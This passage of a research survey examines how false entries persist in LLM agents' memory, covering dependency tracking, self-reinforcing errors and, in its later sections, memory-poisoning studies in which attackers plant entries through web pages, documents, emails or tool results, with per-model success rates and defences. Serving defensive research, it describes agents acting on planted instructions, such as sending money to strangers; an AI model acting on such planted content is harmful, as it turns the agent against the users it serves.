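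The later the search happens, the more it has to cover. Accuracy fell from 73.3% in the cases *TRACE* groups as early to 43.3% in those it groups as late, while token use doubled. In a smaller comparison, CUPMEM, which looks for affected entries whenever new evidence arrives, scored 80.6% to *TRACE*'s 58.9% but used four times as many tokens.

In an ordinary conversation, no annotator or protocol supplies the links between entries, so the model has to find them. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. In its example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent concludes that a review at 3pm is feasible and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The paper's system, StateGraph, collects pairs of entries that might be linked and asks a model whether the second would still hold if the first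 no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same. If not, StateGraph records a strict link. If the second entry would become doubtful, or has other support, it records a weak link.

On StateChangeBench, a purpose-built set of 50 cases, StateGraph recovered the links with an F1 score of 61.7%. (F1 combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found.) It did better at identifying which conclusions to withdraw, scoring 82.7% for conclusions one link away and 75.1% for those three or more links away. A reimplementation of CUPMEM fell from 75.8% to 49.1% over the same distance.

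These results come from a small benchmark by the system's own designers, who did not record how many runs they made. The same model also proposes the links, tests them and checks whether a conclusion has other support. If it misses that a flight rules out a meeting, it may well make the same mistake at every stage.

Tether also relies on a model, but its main test made the links easy to recover. The user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the verdict, and the model recovered 99.8% of the links. A low error rate in each of these systems therefore partly reflects how easy its links were to get.

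### Missed links

Tether became much less safe when dependencies arrived separately from verdicts. The agent published 0.6% of upstream failures when the dependency and verdict arrived together, 9.4% when the dependency came first and 22.1% when it came after the verdict. Missing links explain almost all of the increase. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing objects with a missing link, and 1 of the 370 whose chain of links was complete.

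Wang and colleagues traced where the model lost the links. If the dependency came before the verdict, the model recorded every link whose source it had retrieved while writing the verdict, and no others. The missing links had the same cause as the original problem, which is that the two related facts never appeared together. If the dependency came after the verdict, the model had to amend a verdict that nothing in the session had changed. It often stored the dependency as a separate fact without amending the verdict.

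A few missing links can do a lot of damage. If each link is missing with probability p, a conclusion d links from the failure has a complete chain with probability (1 − p)^d, so the chance of a broken one is

1 − (1 − p)^d.

When Wang and colleagues removed 5%, 10% and 20% of Tether's links at random, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the upstream failures. MemoRepair was far more sensitive to missing links. With 1% missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. The formula gives about the same rates if a typical item depends on a chain of 19 links. Agents that build summaries from summaries could plausibly create chains that long, so a memory would need a nearly perfect record of its links to be safe.

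A complete set of links does not help if the model never records the failure. When a smaller Qwen model wrote the memory, the agent published 30% of upstream failures under Tether, partly because the model had left out 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. Wang and colleagues also replayed real security advisories for the Go programming language. When the user mentioned an advisory in passing and the advisory gave only a range of affected versions, the agent published about two thirds of the versions that were themselves affected, with or without Tether.

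### Needless re-checks

Extra links are less dangerous than missing ones because they only cause unnecessary checks. Adding false links equal to 20% of the real ones doubled the number of checks per unaffected object, from 0.15 to 0.30, but did not reduce safety.

Some of this is deliberate in Tether, which also withdraws a verdict when a newer version of anything the verdict depends on appears, even if the old version hasn't failed. As a result, it withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still sound. A successful re-check doesn't clear the withdrawal, so the agent has to repeat the check every time it needs the verdict. But in the Go test, Tether let through 54% of upstream failures from advisories mentioned in passing without this rule, and none with it.

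Tether also treats every link as essential. This is right for software whose components must all pass, but a belief can have several independent reasons. StateGraph therefore looks for other support before it withdraws a conclusion. Without that step, the share of sound entries it withdrew rose from 5.2% to 21.0%. The search has to exclude support that depends on the failed premise, or the agent could keep a conclusion by citing something derived from that same conclusion.

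### Noticing a change and repairing the entry

Withdrawing a conclusion is enough if the agent can settle the question by running a check. Often, though, it has to work out a new answer, which it may get wrong. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates withdrawing the old answer from working out the new one. Its simulated assistant derives entries, such as a list of important contacts, from a year of a person's records. The person defines "important" by the number of one-off meetings in a recent period, and may later change the definition.

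Let m be the share of changed entries that the memory fails to notice, r the share of re-derived entries that are correct, and a the share of the rest that are correct anyway. The overall accuracy on changed entries is then

(1 − m)r + ma.

For entries that depend on such definitions, a memory that never detected a change of definition was correct 7.5% of the time. One that detected nearly every change was correct 6.7% of the time, because the small Qwen model that recalculated the lists usually got them wrong. When exact code did the recalculation, every re-derived entry was correct. None of four open-weight models re-derived more than 25% of these entries correctly after any kind of change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 re-derived 91.8% correctly when it had every relevant record, but it had to process up to 44,357 tokens to produce one entry.

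MemShift also tests a common shortcut for provenance, which is to link each entry to the records the model cited when writing it. These links missed 16.9% of changed entries when records were revised and 32.4% when definitions changed. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant only after the model wrote the entry, such as a new meeting that makes someone an important contact. The engineer's 200 MB import is such a record. It refutes the size limit, but the agent could not have cited it a month earlier.

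Linking each entry to a whole source, such as the calendar, catches nearly all of these changes. But some part of every source changed between checks, so this method also withdrew at least 99.3% of the entries that were still correct, which in practice meant rebuilding the memory from scratch each time.

### Keeping withdrawn entries

Tracing a failure back through the links requires the old entries, and so does answering questions about the past. For example, someone who has moved from Sydney to San Francisco needs new restaurant suggestions but might still ask where they used to eat. In the PACMI experiments, a system that rewrote outdated entries in place correctly answered 42% of questions about earlier facts, while PACMI, which kept the original text, correctly answered all of them.

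*TRACE* allows rejected entries to stay in an audit store that the returning agent can't use for its work. In Tether, the entry keeps its original verdict, and only the version the agent reads changes. If someone withdrew the revocation of onyx v4 and the key passed again, the old verdict on grouse v2 would read as "passed" the next time the agent retrieved it.

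## How do an agent's own errors reinforce themselves?

An agent that keeps records of its past tasks uses them as examples for later ones. If a record contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it, and the repeated mistake becomes part of a new record to copy. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely agents copy their past work and how this affects their performance over time.

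### Copying past work

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network from its traffic. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four records of similar past tasks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes in it.

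Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and then followed one of four rules for storing its own work. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that passes a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

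Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for the first two agents and made almost no difference to the third. The last rule represents a careful human reviewer, since an agent at work has no list of right answers. A language model was a much less dependable reviewer. Using one nearly doubled the health-records agent's accuracy but made the driving agent perform worse than storing nothing.

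Agents with different stores also retrieved different examples, so the table doesn't prove that copied errors hurt performance. To separate the two, Xiong and colleagues ran a variant of the driving agent that retrieved the same past tasks but showed the correct path for each one instead of the agent's own. When the agent stored everything, or whatever the language model approved, it fell further behind this variant as it worked. The two differed only in the errors in the examples, so those errors caused the gap. With the strict check, the agent caught up and eventually did slightly better than the variant.

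Deleting bad records afterwards helped only when the judge of the agent's results was reliable. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When the judge knew the right answers, this raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the same kind of deletion cut accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it sometimes removed useful records.

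### How a deleted rule can return

Accurate records can also lead an agent back to a false rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A false rule shapes what the agent does, the agent logs its actions, and it later infers a rule from those logs. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the logs, so the agent can infer the false rule again.

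In the import example, suppose the engineer deletes the entry about the 50 MB limit, the line in the summary, and the rule "always split imports". The thirty logs of split imports remain because they are accurate. The next time the agent tidies its memory, it finds logs of thirty large files that it split, all of which loaded. It may well conclude that it should split large files.

The logs don't support that conclusion. Split files load whether or not the database has a limit, so if L is the claim that it has one,

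P(30 successes | L) / P(30 successes | not L) ≈ 1,

and the thirty logs leave the odds of L where they were. Loading a large file in one piece would have tested the claim, but the rule stopped the agent from trying.

Wang and colleagues divide the risk into three parts. Let q be the chance that the logs behind a new rule include one that the agent produced with a faulty rule in its context. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty as well, and η the chance that the memory system accepts it. The chance that a faulty rule enters the store in this way is

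q × α × η.

Deleting the original rule prevents new logs of this kind but leaves the existing ones in the store. The agent can keep using them until it stops retrieving them or someone adds the missing explanation.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the logs but not the rules. When a task requires guidance, the agent writes it from the logs and discards it afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks. On household tasks in a simulated world, discarding it raised the success rate of Llama-4-Scout from 26.7% to 54.7%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next from 92.7% to 96.0%. In a simulated web shop, the gains were 12.3 and 6.7 percentage points.

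These gains don't show that rules return through the logs, because a stored rule can also do harm when the agent retrieves it again. Discarding the guidance prevents that direct reuse, but the agent could still relearn the rule from its logs. Wang and colleagues' evidence for this loop is an association between earlier rules and the ones that agents later drew from their logs, but they flagged rules as faulty because poor results accompanied them. Hard tasks could produce poor results and poor rules at every stage without one rule causing the next. A direct test would delete a false rule, keep the logs made under it, and compare the agent's next rule with one drawn from logs made without it.

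### Bad lessons from correct solutions

An agent can write itself bad lessons even when everything it learns from is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, began with 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a pattern from a few examples. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. It then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions in front of it, updating a set of written lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 54% of the puzzles when it had its lessons to consult. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the experiments put the failures at about 46%.)

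When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in a single pass, it still solved every one. The solutions were the same as when it updated its lessons repeatedly, so the repeated updating caused the damage.

Some of the drop could be luck, because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the model had already solved. But luck is unlikely to explain most of it, because in a larger version of the experiment, with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten.

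Some lessons were wrong because the model grouped puzzles that only looked alike. Others left out the conditions under which they applied, or fitted the puzzles the model had seen so closely that they failed on simple variations. In the simulated web shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying anything, and removing it raised the agent's success rate.

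Zhang and colleagues then changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its lessons.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites earlier lessons | 43.2 |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0 |
| Only adds lessons, and does not see the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Writes no lessons and keeps the full records | 76.6 |

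Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but these figures suggest that the effect of earlier lessons on later ones matters more. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. This is better evidence of self-reinforcement than the association in the agents' logs, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result. However, it concerns a shorter loop, in which the model reads an old lesson while writing a new one, so the error doesn't have to pass through the agent's actions.

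Newer models show a similar pattern when they manage their own memory. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent freely inspect, revise and delete what it had stored, and tested it with four models.

| Model | Accuracy without memory (%) | Highest accuracy with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
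| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Choosing the highest point after seeing the results slightly exaggerates each decline. Claude Sonnet 5 also still did better with its memory than without it, so a memory can be useful even as it gets worse.

### Following a single error

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tracked what happens to individual errors, which a fall in accuracy doesn't show. The study used an assistant that discusses text and photographs with a user. In 133 cases, the researchers changed a fact in the assistant's memory entries to a plausible wrong value, then let the conversation continue while the assistant merged and updated its entries as usual.

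At the end, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. The assistant answered the relevant question wrongly in 45% of cases, compared with 2% after a control edit that only reordered the sentences. It cited the altered entry as evidence in 97% of its wrong answers. The error raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory held the right fact, but by only 10 when something did.

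When Jiang and colleagues removed a fact instead of changing it, the failure rate rose by 25 points, compared with 43 for a wrong value. An assistant with a gap in its memory can sometimes find the answer elsewhere or decline to give one, so deleting a false entry is probably worth doing even without a replacement.

An error can also persist outside the memory store, in the conversation itself. If an assistant wrongly tells a user that a meeting is on Thursday, the user may assume this in their next question. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two routes in *When Errors Become Memories*. In each of their 15-turn conversations, the assistant gave a wrong answer at turn 3. The researchers passed this answer to the part of the system that updates memory, to the simulated user who asks the next question, to both, or to neither.

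The error faded from replies over time. With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, the share of replies containing the error was 58 percentage points higher than in the error-free version one turn later, but only 4 points higher after twelve turns. With OLMo3-7B, the difference fell from 64 points to 7. The error lasted longer in memory, and direct questions could still elicit it after it had disappeared from ordinary replies.

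How long the wrong answer lasted in memory depended on the system's design. A system that rewrote its whole memory after every turn gradually lost the error, while one that stored each exchange separately kept it. Rewriting did a lot of damage to good lessons, but it evidently gradually removes bad information too. These figures cover only conversations in which the wrong answer had entered memory, so they don't show how often that happens.

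Xiao and colleagues also tested repairs three turns after the mistake. They replaced the memory, the conversation, or both with versions from a run without the mistake, then asked direct questions about the fact. They also had runs with the mistake left in place, so readers can calculate from the results how much of its influence survived each repair.

| What the researchers restored | Remaining effect of the error | Surviving influence |
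|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | 1 |
| The conversation | 0.129 | 0.72 |
| The memory | 0.053 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.003 | 0.02 |

Even a perfect repair of the memory left about 30% of the error's effect, because the error was still in the conversation. Real repairs will usually leave more, since nobody has a copy of the memory from a history without the mistake.

An error can persist even when the agent keeps seeing evidence against it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated environment that rewrites a short summary of its situation after every action. One summary placed the agent in the bathroom, with a metal pot that held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next summary corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

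The claim about the pot survived several more updates, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but no summary corrected it. The location had been corrected but later became wrong again. Choi and colleagues chose this run after the fact to illustrate the problem, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

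### Why agents rarely catch their own mistakes

If a wrong memory entry leads a model to a wrong answer, checking that answer against memory will usually show that the two agree. Jiang and colleagues had their assistant look for faults in its own answers without telling it which were wrong. It found none in two thirds of the cases with an altered fact. When they told it that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to how it had used the entry rather than to the entry itself, which seemed to support the answer.

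Repair worked somewhat better on errors that arose naturally. In a larger test with a smaller model, the assistant initially got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong. Checking every answer corrected 94 of these, or 20%, but introduced errors into 44 of the 1,244 answers that had been right. Overall accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.6%. Jiang and colleagues discarded each repair before the next question, so it is unclear whether keeping the repairs would raise or lower accuracy over a longer period.

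Outside information helps most where the entries all agree. Jiang and colleagues, in their tests on inserted errors of all kinds, told the assistant whether its answer was right and allowed up to five attempts. It found the stage where the error began in 67% of failures and recovered the correct answer in 62%. For the import limit, the equivalent is the engineer reading the database's own records. The agent could not have found out about the credential by rereading its thirty logs.

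### How many entries end up wrong?

In a simple model of how copying affects a memory store over time, an agent retrieves one entry at random before each task and writes one new entry afterwards. The new entry is wrong with probability b if the retrieved entry is sound and with probability f if the retrieved entry is wrong, where f is higher than b because the agent tends to copy.

Let w be the share of entries that are wrong. If each generation of entries replaces the last, the share in the next generation is

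w′ = (1 − w)b + wf.

The share stops changing when w′ = w, which gives

w = b / (1 − f + b).

With b = 0.1 and f = 0.6, this is 0.1 / 0.5, so 20% of the entries are wrong. If the agent never copied errors, f would equal b and only 10% would be wrong. Copying doubles the number of errors in the store, even though the agent makes no more mistakes of its own.

Suppose an engineer finds and deletes every wrong entry. The next generation is 10% wrong because the agent still makes new mistakes. The following generations are 15%, 17.5% and 18.75% wrong, and the share soon returns to nearly 20% because deleting the errors did not change how the agent fills the store.

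Halving b to 0.05 lowers the long-run share of wrong entries to about 11%, and halving f to 0.3 lowers it to 12.5%. If the agent repeated errors more often, with f = 0.9, half of the store would eventually be wrong. Filters on what the agent writes are one way to change b and f.

A clean-up lasts longer in a store that keeps its old entries. If n₀ sound entries remain after the deletion and the store then grows to n entries, the expected share of wrong ones is

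w = [b / (1 − f + b)] × [1 − (n₀/n)^(1 − f + b)].

With the original values of b and f, a store that restarts with 100 sound entries is 10% wrong at 400 entries and 18% wrong at 10,000. A large body of sound entries keeps the error rate down for a long time, provided the agent keeps retrieving them.

These numbers are illustrative. The model also assumes that a wrong entry has the same effect no matter how many other entries agree with it, and that every store with the same b and f approaches the same level. Results from experiments with real models have been less orderly.

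### When errors don't build up

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten records about an invented company, such as a financial figure of 68.91 million. Some records had one digit wrong. At each step, the model saw eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store as a new record. Every record stayed in the store, and each run lasted 150 steps.

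In the main test, nine of the ten starting records were false. Four of the five models wrote the false figure at a lower rate than its share of the store, so on average their writes lowered that share. Yet 68% to 82% of their runs ended with mostly false records in the store, as did every run with the fifth model.

Only 3.6% of the 220 runs ended in between, with 31% to 51% of their records false. If the results had been spread evenly, 20.6% would have. Two runs with the model Gemma 3 show how early runs could diverge. In both, seven of the model's first eight records were false. The model answered correctly in one run and finished with 7% of its records false, but gave the false figure in the other and finished with 99%.

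The simple model's steady share of 20% would therefore be a poor description of stores like these. The models in the experiment read eight records at a time and were more likely to write the false figure when more of those records contained it, so an early run of true or false answers could sustain itself. When Chen and colleagues simulated a reader that ignored the records and gave the false figure at a fixed rate, many more runs ended with an intermediate share of false records. They also point to related work on memories that overwrite old entries, where the share of errors settles at a steady level.

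Corrections worked much better early on. Chen and colleagues forced 15 of the 150 answers in a run to be true and varied when those answers came. The store ended mostly false in 20% of runs when the forced answers came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced, 40% when they came last and 47% when no answers were forced. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but a repeat with 220 runs for each schedule produced the same ranking.

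A later correction has less effect partly because the store is larger by then. Adding one true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), which cuts it by about 9% when the store holds ten records but by less than 1% when it holds 150. In a further test, 45 true answers at the end of a run did no better than none, while 45 at the start left only 7% of stores mostly false. A correcting note that would have fixed the error in an agent's first week may therefore do little after a year of entries that repeat it.

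How an agent retrieves its entries also affects whether errors take over. When Chen and colleagues started a store with ten records, one of them false, and retrieved at random, 53% of runs ended mostly false. When they retrieved by similarity to the question, as most memory systems do, only 3% did. Similarity search returned almost the same records every time, which preserved whatever majority the store began with. This helps a store that starts out mostly correct, but when nine of the ten starting records were false, every run with similarity search ended mostly false.

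Knowledge from training also gives models some protection against copying errors. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 real capital cities. When every record the models saw was false, they copied the error 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Details of a company's staging database are among the facts an agent knows least well, so it has little of this protection when it reads its notes about them.

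Some agents may hardly accumulate errors at all. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tested rules for deciding which memory entries to keep, using GPT-5-mini on simulated household tasks. Over 100 to 200 tasks, bad entries did not build up on their own, and the choice of rule made no detectable difference to success. The rules differed in retrieval accuracy only when 75% of the entries the researchers added were artificial distractors.

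The agent scored close to the ceiling on that benchmark. On a separate set of 50 tasks, it solved 39 without memory and 47 to 49 with it, so it had few failures to learn from. This corresponds to a small b in the simple model. With b = 0.02 and f still at 0.6, fewer than 5% of entries would end up wrong. Llama-4-Scout is much weaker on the same kind of household task, and its success rate fell by about half when it stored its own guidance, although the two systems differ in more than the model.

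## What do deliberately planted entries show about persistence?

When an agent makes an honest mistake, researchers rarely know exactly when the false claim entered its memory or which later entries came from it. If they plant the false entry themselves, they know when it entered and can trace what came from it. Security researchers do this to study memory poisoning, in which an attacker puts a false or harmful entry into an agent's memory. Their experiments also show how long a false entry lasts and how much it affects later entries.

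### Written, retrieved and acted on

A planted entry has an effect only if the agent writes it to memory, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. The chance of all three is

P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved).

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory about the user stays unused until a later conversation touches on its subject. The attacker cannot access the memory store and controls only something the user asks the assistant to read, such as a web page or a shared document.

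In 500 of the 700 test cases, the false memory concerned things like the user's preferences or beliefs. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it wrote the false memory in 99.8% of these cases. In the other 200, the false memory would change how an agent used its tools. The table gives percentages for these 200 cases, and its "acted on" columns count only sessions in which the entry was in the context.

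| Model | Wrote the entry | Retrieved it, related request | Acted on it, related request | Retrieved it, unrelated request | Acted on it, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 13 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 15 | 11 |

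The researchers added false memories directly to every model's store so that their measurements of the later stages did not depend on how many each model had written. Almost all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's protection came at the first stage, when memories are written. Multiplying its three rates for related requests gives about 4%, but it still acted on a false entry 60% of the time once the entry was in its context.

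On unrelated requests, the same multiplication without the write stage gives only 1% to 2%. A false entry can therefore stay in memory through weeks of other work without visible effect, so a lack of visible errors after a retraction is poor evidence that the retraction worked.

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tracked 310 planted entries across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, 84.2% of the entries reached memory, 76.1% were later recalled, 53.7% influenced the agents' decisions, and 50.3% led to the harmful outcome. The largest drop came between recall and decision, but about seven in ten recalled entries still influenced a decision.

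### Why these are not base rates for mistakes

Attackers choose content that they expect agents to store. GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs when attacked with an existing method, and 99.8% with the method that Pulipaka and colleagues had optimised. The rate therefore depends heavily on how well the attacker prepared the content, so it is weak evidence of how often agents store false information by accident.

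Honest errors also enter memory differently from planted ones. In the import example, the agent concluded on its own that the database had a 50 MB limit and decided to write that down. The important rate for such errors is how often agents reach false conclusions that seem worth keeping, and poisoning studies do not measure it.

Results from the later stages probably apply better to honest errors. Similarity search works the same way whoever wrote the entry, and an agent that writes about imports while importing a file will use words that match later requests about imports. At the last stage, the figures for planted entries could even be too low for honest errors, because many planted entries call for something a model may recognise as suspicious, such as sending money to a stranger, whereas splitting a file looks harmless. None of these studies compares the two kinds of entry directly.

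### Readier memory, greater exposure

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much depends on the agent's design. The paper introduces MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases, and uses it to test two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the model can't explain the difference in their results.

HERMES saved 66.7% of the planted entries to memory, and 64.7% of those influenced what it did in a later session. For OpenClaw, the figures were 34.3% and 17.4%. Overall, roughly 43% of the planted entries influenced a later session in HERMES, and roughly 6% did in OpenClaw.

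HERMES has looser rules than OpenClaw about what to store, and it loads its persistent memory into the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Their storage rates differed most for false statements presented as ordinary facts, the planted entries that most resemble honest errors. HERMES stored 64.5% of these and OpenClaw 8.3%. Storing and retrieving memories so readily is also supposed to help an agent on long tasks, so a developer who restricts it could make the agent worse at them.

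Dash and colleagues also tested four defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. The best defence detected 84.4% of the planted content that contained explicit commands or triggers, but only 42.5% of the content that read like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not improve its overall detection rate. An honest error contains no hidden instructions, so a detector that looks for them would have even less to find.

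In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (July 2026) measured how much protection reduces usefulness. They sent false information through emails and calendar invitations to agents with five memory designs, each running on four models. The agents stored about 98% of it, and it altered their behaviour in about 60% of cases. The least affected design was ExpeL, which treats stored items as examples of past work rather than as facts. Its behaviour changed in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. How a system presents an entry seems to affect how much the agent relies on it.

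Torres and colleagues then added a check on what the agents saved and a screen on what they retrieved. With three of the models, the strictest check cut the share of planted entries that reached memory to an average of 15%. An existing check that judges only whether an entry will be useful let in 84%. When the strictest check and the screen were used together, fewer than 12% of attacks on those three models succeeded on average.

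The filter also typically lowered the accuracy of answers about a simulated working week by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It worked much worse with the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, which blocked true and false entries alike under the loosest check and admitted 77% of the planted ones under the strictest. How much accuracy a filter loses therefore depends on how well its model can judge an entry. Torres and colleagues designed the accuracy test themselves, and their attackers did not know about the defence, so the same protection may reduce accuracy more in practice.

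The strict check looks for signs of harm, such as orders to the agent, sensitive content or an untrusted source. An entry such as "The staging database rejects imports over 50 MB" would probably pass because it states a fact with an obvious use.

### Up to sixty sessions later

Yang and colleagues followed a single planted observation for longer than the other studies. In MemoryDojo, the false content appears once, in the result of a tool call, usually in the first session. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, in runs of up to 60 sessions, while one of five memory systems updates its store.

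The researchers distinguished the entries written in that first session from copies that appeared later. In runs limited to one kind of work, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one later copy, depending on the memory system. The range was 37% to 63% when the researchers optimised the content for each system. Deleting the original entries just before those sessions would probably not have stopped the false content from reaching the agent.

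MemoryDojo leaves retrieved entries out of the session records it sends to memory, so that old entries aren't copied automatically. The copies that did appear came from the agent repeating or acting on the planted content, or from the memory system working it into another entry. Accidental errors can also return to memory through records of what the agent did. Copying could be more common in systems that show the model its old entries while it writes new ones.

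The planted entries' effect on each session mostly faded. In runs that mixed four kinds of work, agents on four of the five systems did what the attacker wanted in a smaller share of tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten. The share stayed at about 15% for Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the context. When the store already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the effect shrank for every system and disappeared for Letta.

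The number of chances to do harm builds up over later tasks. In those fuller stores, agents using the memory system Memora followed the planted content in only 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of runs. If each of twenty sessions carried an independent 5% risk, we would expect at least one failure in 64% of runs. The actual figure is lower partly because the failures cluster in some runs.

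An entry that arrives early generally has more influence. When Yang and colleagues planted the optimised content halfway through a run instead of at the start, the share of later tasks it affected fell from 46% to 7% for Letta and from 44% to 32% for A-Mem, although it rose slightly for Mem0.

### Taking the planted entry out

Most of these studies stop once the attack has succeeded. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also removed the planted entry and measured how much of its effect remained. They took cases in which the agent had stored and retrieved the entry, then regenerated the answer without it. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's aim.

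| What the researchers planted | With the planted content | After removing it | Surviving influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | 37.4 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Several entries that do harm only in combination | 86.2 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| An entry that matters only in a certain situation | 53.9 | 3.0 | 0.06 |

The last column assumes a control rate of zero, which is safe because almost no answers matched the attacker's aim in runs without planted content. Gao and colleagues also deleted the planted content from the store and ran retrieval again, so that other entries could take its place. Between 90.5% and 96.4% of the corrupted answers then became clean.

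This is close to complete recovery, but the question came right after the planting, before the agent had done any work that could lead to derived entries. In the cases with several entries, the researchers also knew exactly which ones to remove, whereas an engineer would first have to find them. If a false claim persists after its entry is deleted, something else in the store or the context probably still contains it.

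Chen and colleagues asked the agents to repair the stores themselves, with a general request that did not identify the planted entry. The agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but they both removed it and kept every harmless entry they should have in only 56.1%. With A-Mem as the memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, the rate of fully successful repairs was 93% in OpenClaw and 24% in HERMES, so the memory system and model alone don't determine how well a repair will go. Chen and colleagues judged these repairs by inspecting the stores, so the results don't show whether the planted content still influenced the agents' actions.

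A false claim is harder to remove when it shares an entry with true information. In recovery tests reported in *memorywire* (2026), using provenance and rolling back the store worked best overall. But when a planted instruction was in an otherwise true entry, every automatic method that tried to preserve the true part failed. A project summary that includes the incorrect import limit among accurate details would pose the same problem.

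In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) lower the retrieval score of suspicious entries step by step instead of deleting them. This cut the success of one type of attack by more than 95%. Their system finds these entries by testing how stable each entry's vector is under small random changes, since planted entries tend to be unusually unstable. The test would probably miss an accidental error that the agent wrote in its normal way.

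None of these studies deletes a planted entry after many sessions of work and then compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour in a run that never contained the entry. MemoryDojo lets copies of the entry form but does not delete the original, and Gao and colleagues delete the original before copies can form.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent whose memory held the wrong label for a button in three places: a raw observation, a statement derived from it and a short answer. Some repair methods deleted the faulty entries, but the agent still could not give the right answer. Another method deleted all three and then produced the wrong label again. The paper's own method also had the agent look at the page again, which recovered the correct label.

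Deleted entries can also come back from their sources. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), the researchers deleted an ordinary itinerary entry and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After the agent sat idle for 11 minutes, an entry reappeared because the source content and the conversation history were still available. A planted entry could return the same way from the email or document that carried it. That source is usually safe to remove, unlike the accurate logs behind an error such as the import limit.

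## How sure should an agent be before it writes something down?

A false entry often keeps some of its influence after it is retracted, so an agent needs to be surer before it writes something down than it would if retraction always worked. In that case, it could write down anything plausible and fix its mistakes later. The formula below, an illustration that does not come from any published study, gives a rough idea of how much surer the agent needs to be.

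### A write threshold

Suppose an agent will use an entry N times. If the entry is true, each use brings a benefit b, compared with having no entry. If it is false, each of the n₁ uses before the retraction does harm h, and each of the n₂ uses afterwards does harm rh, where r is the surviving influence. Cleaning up costs K. A false entry therefore costs

C = h(n₁ + r n₂) + K.

If the claim is true with probability p, writing it down gains pbN − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive only if

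p > C / (C + bN).

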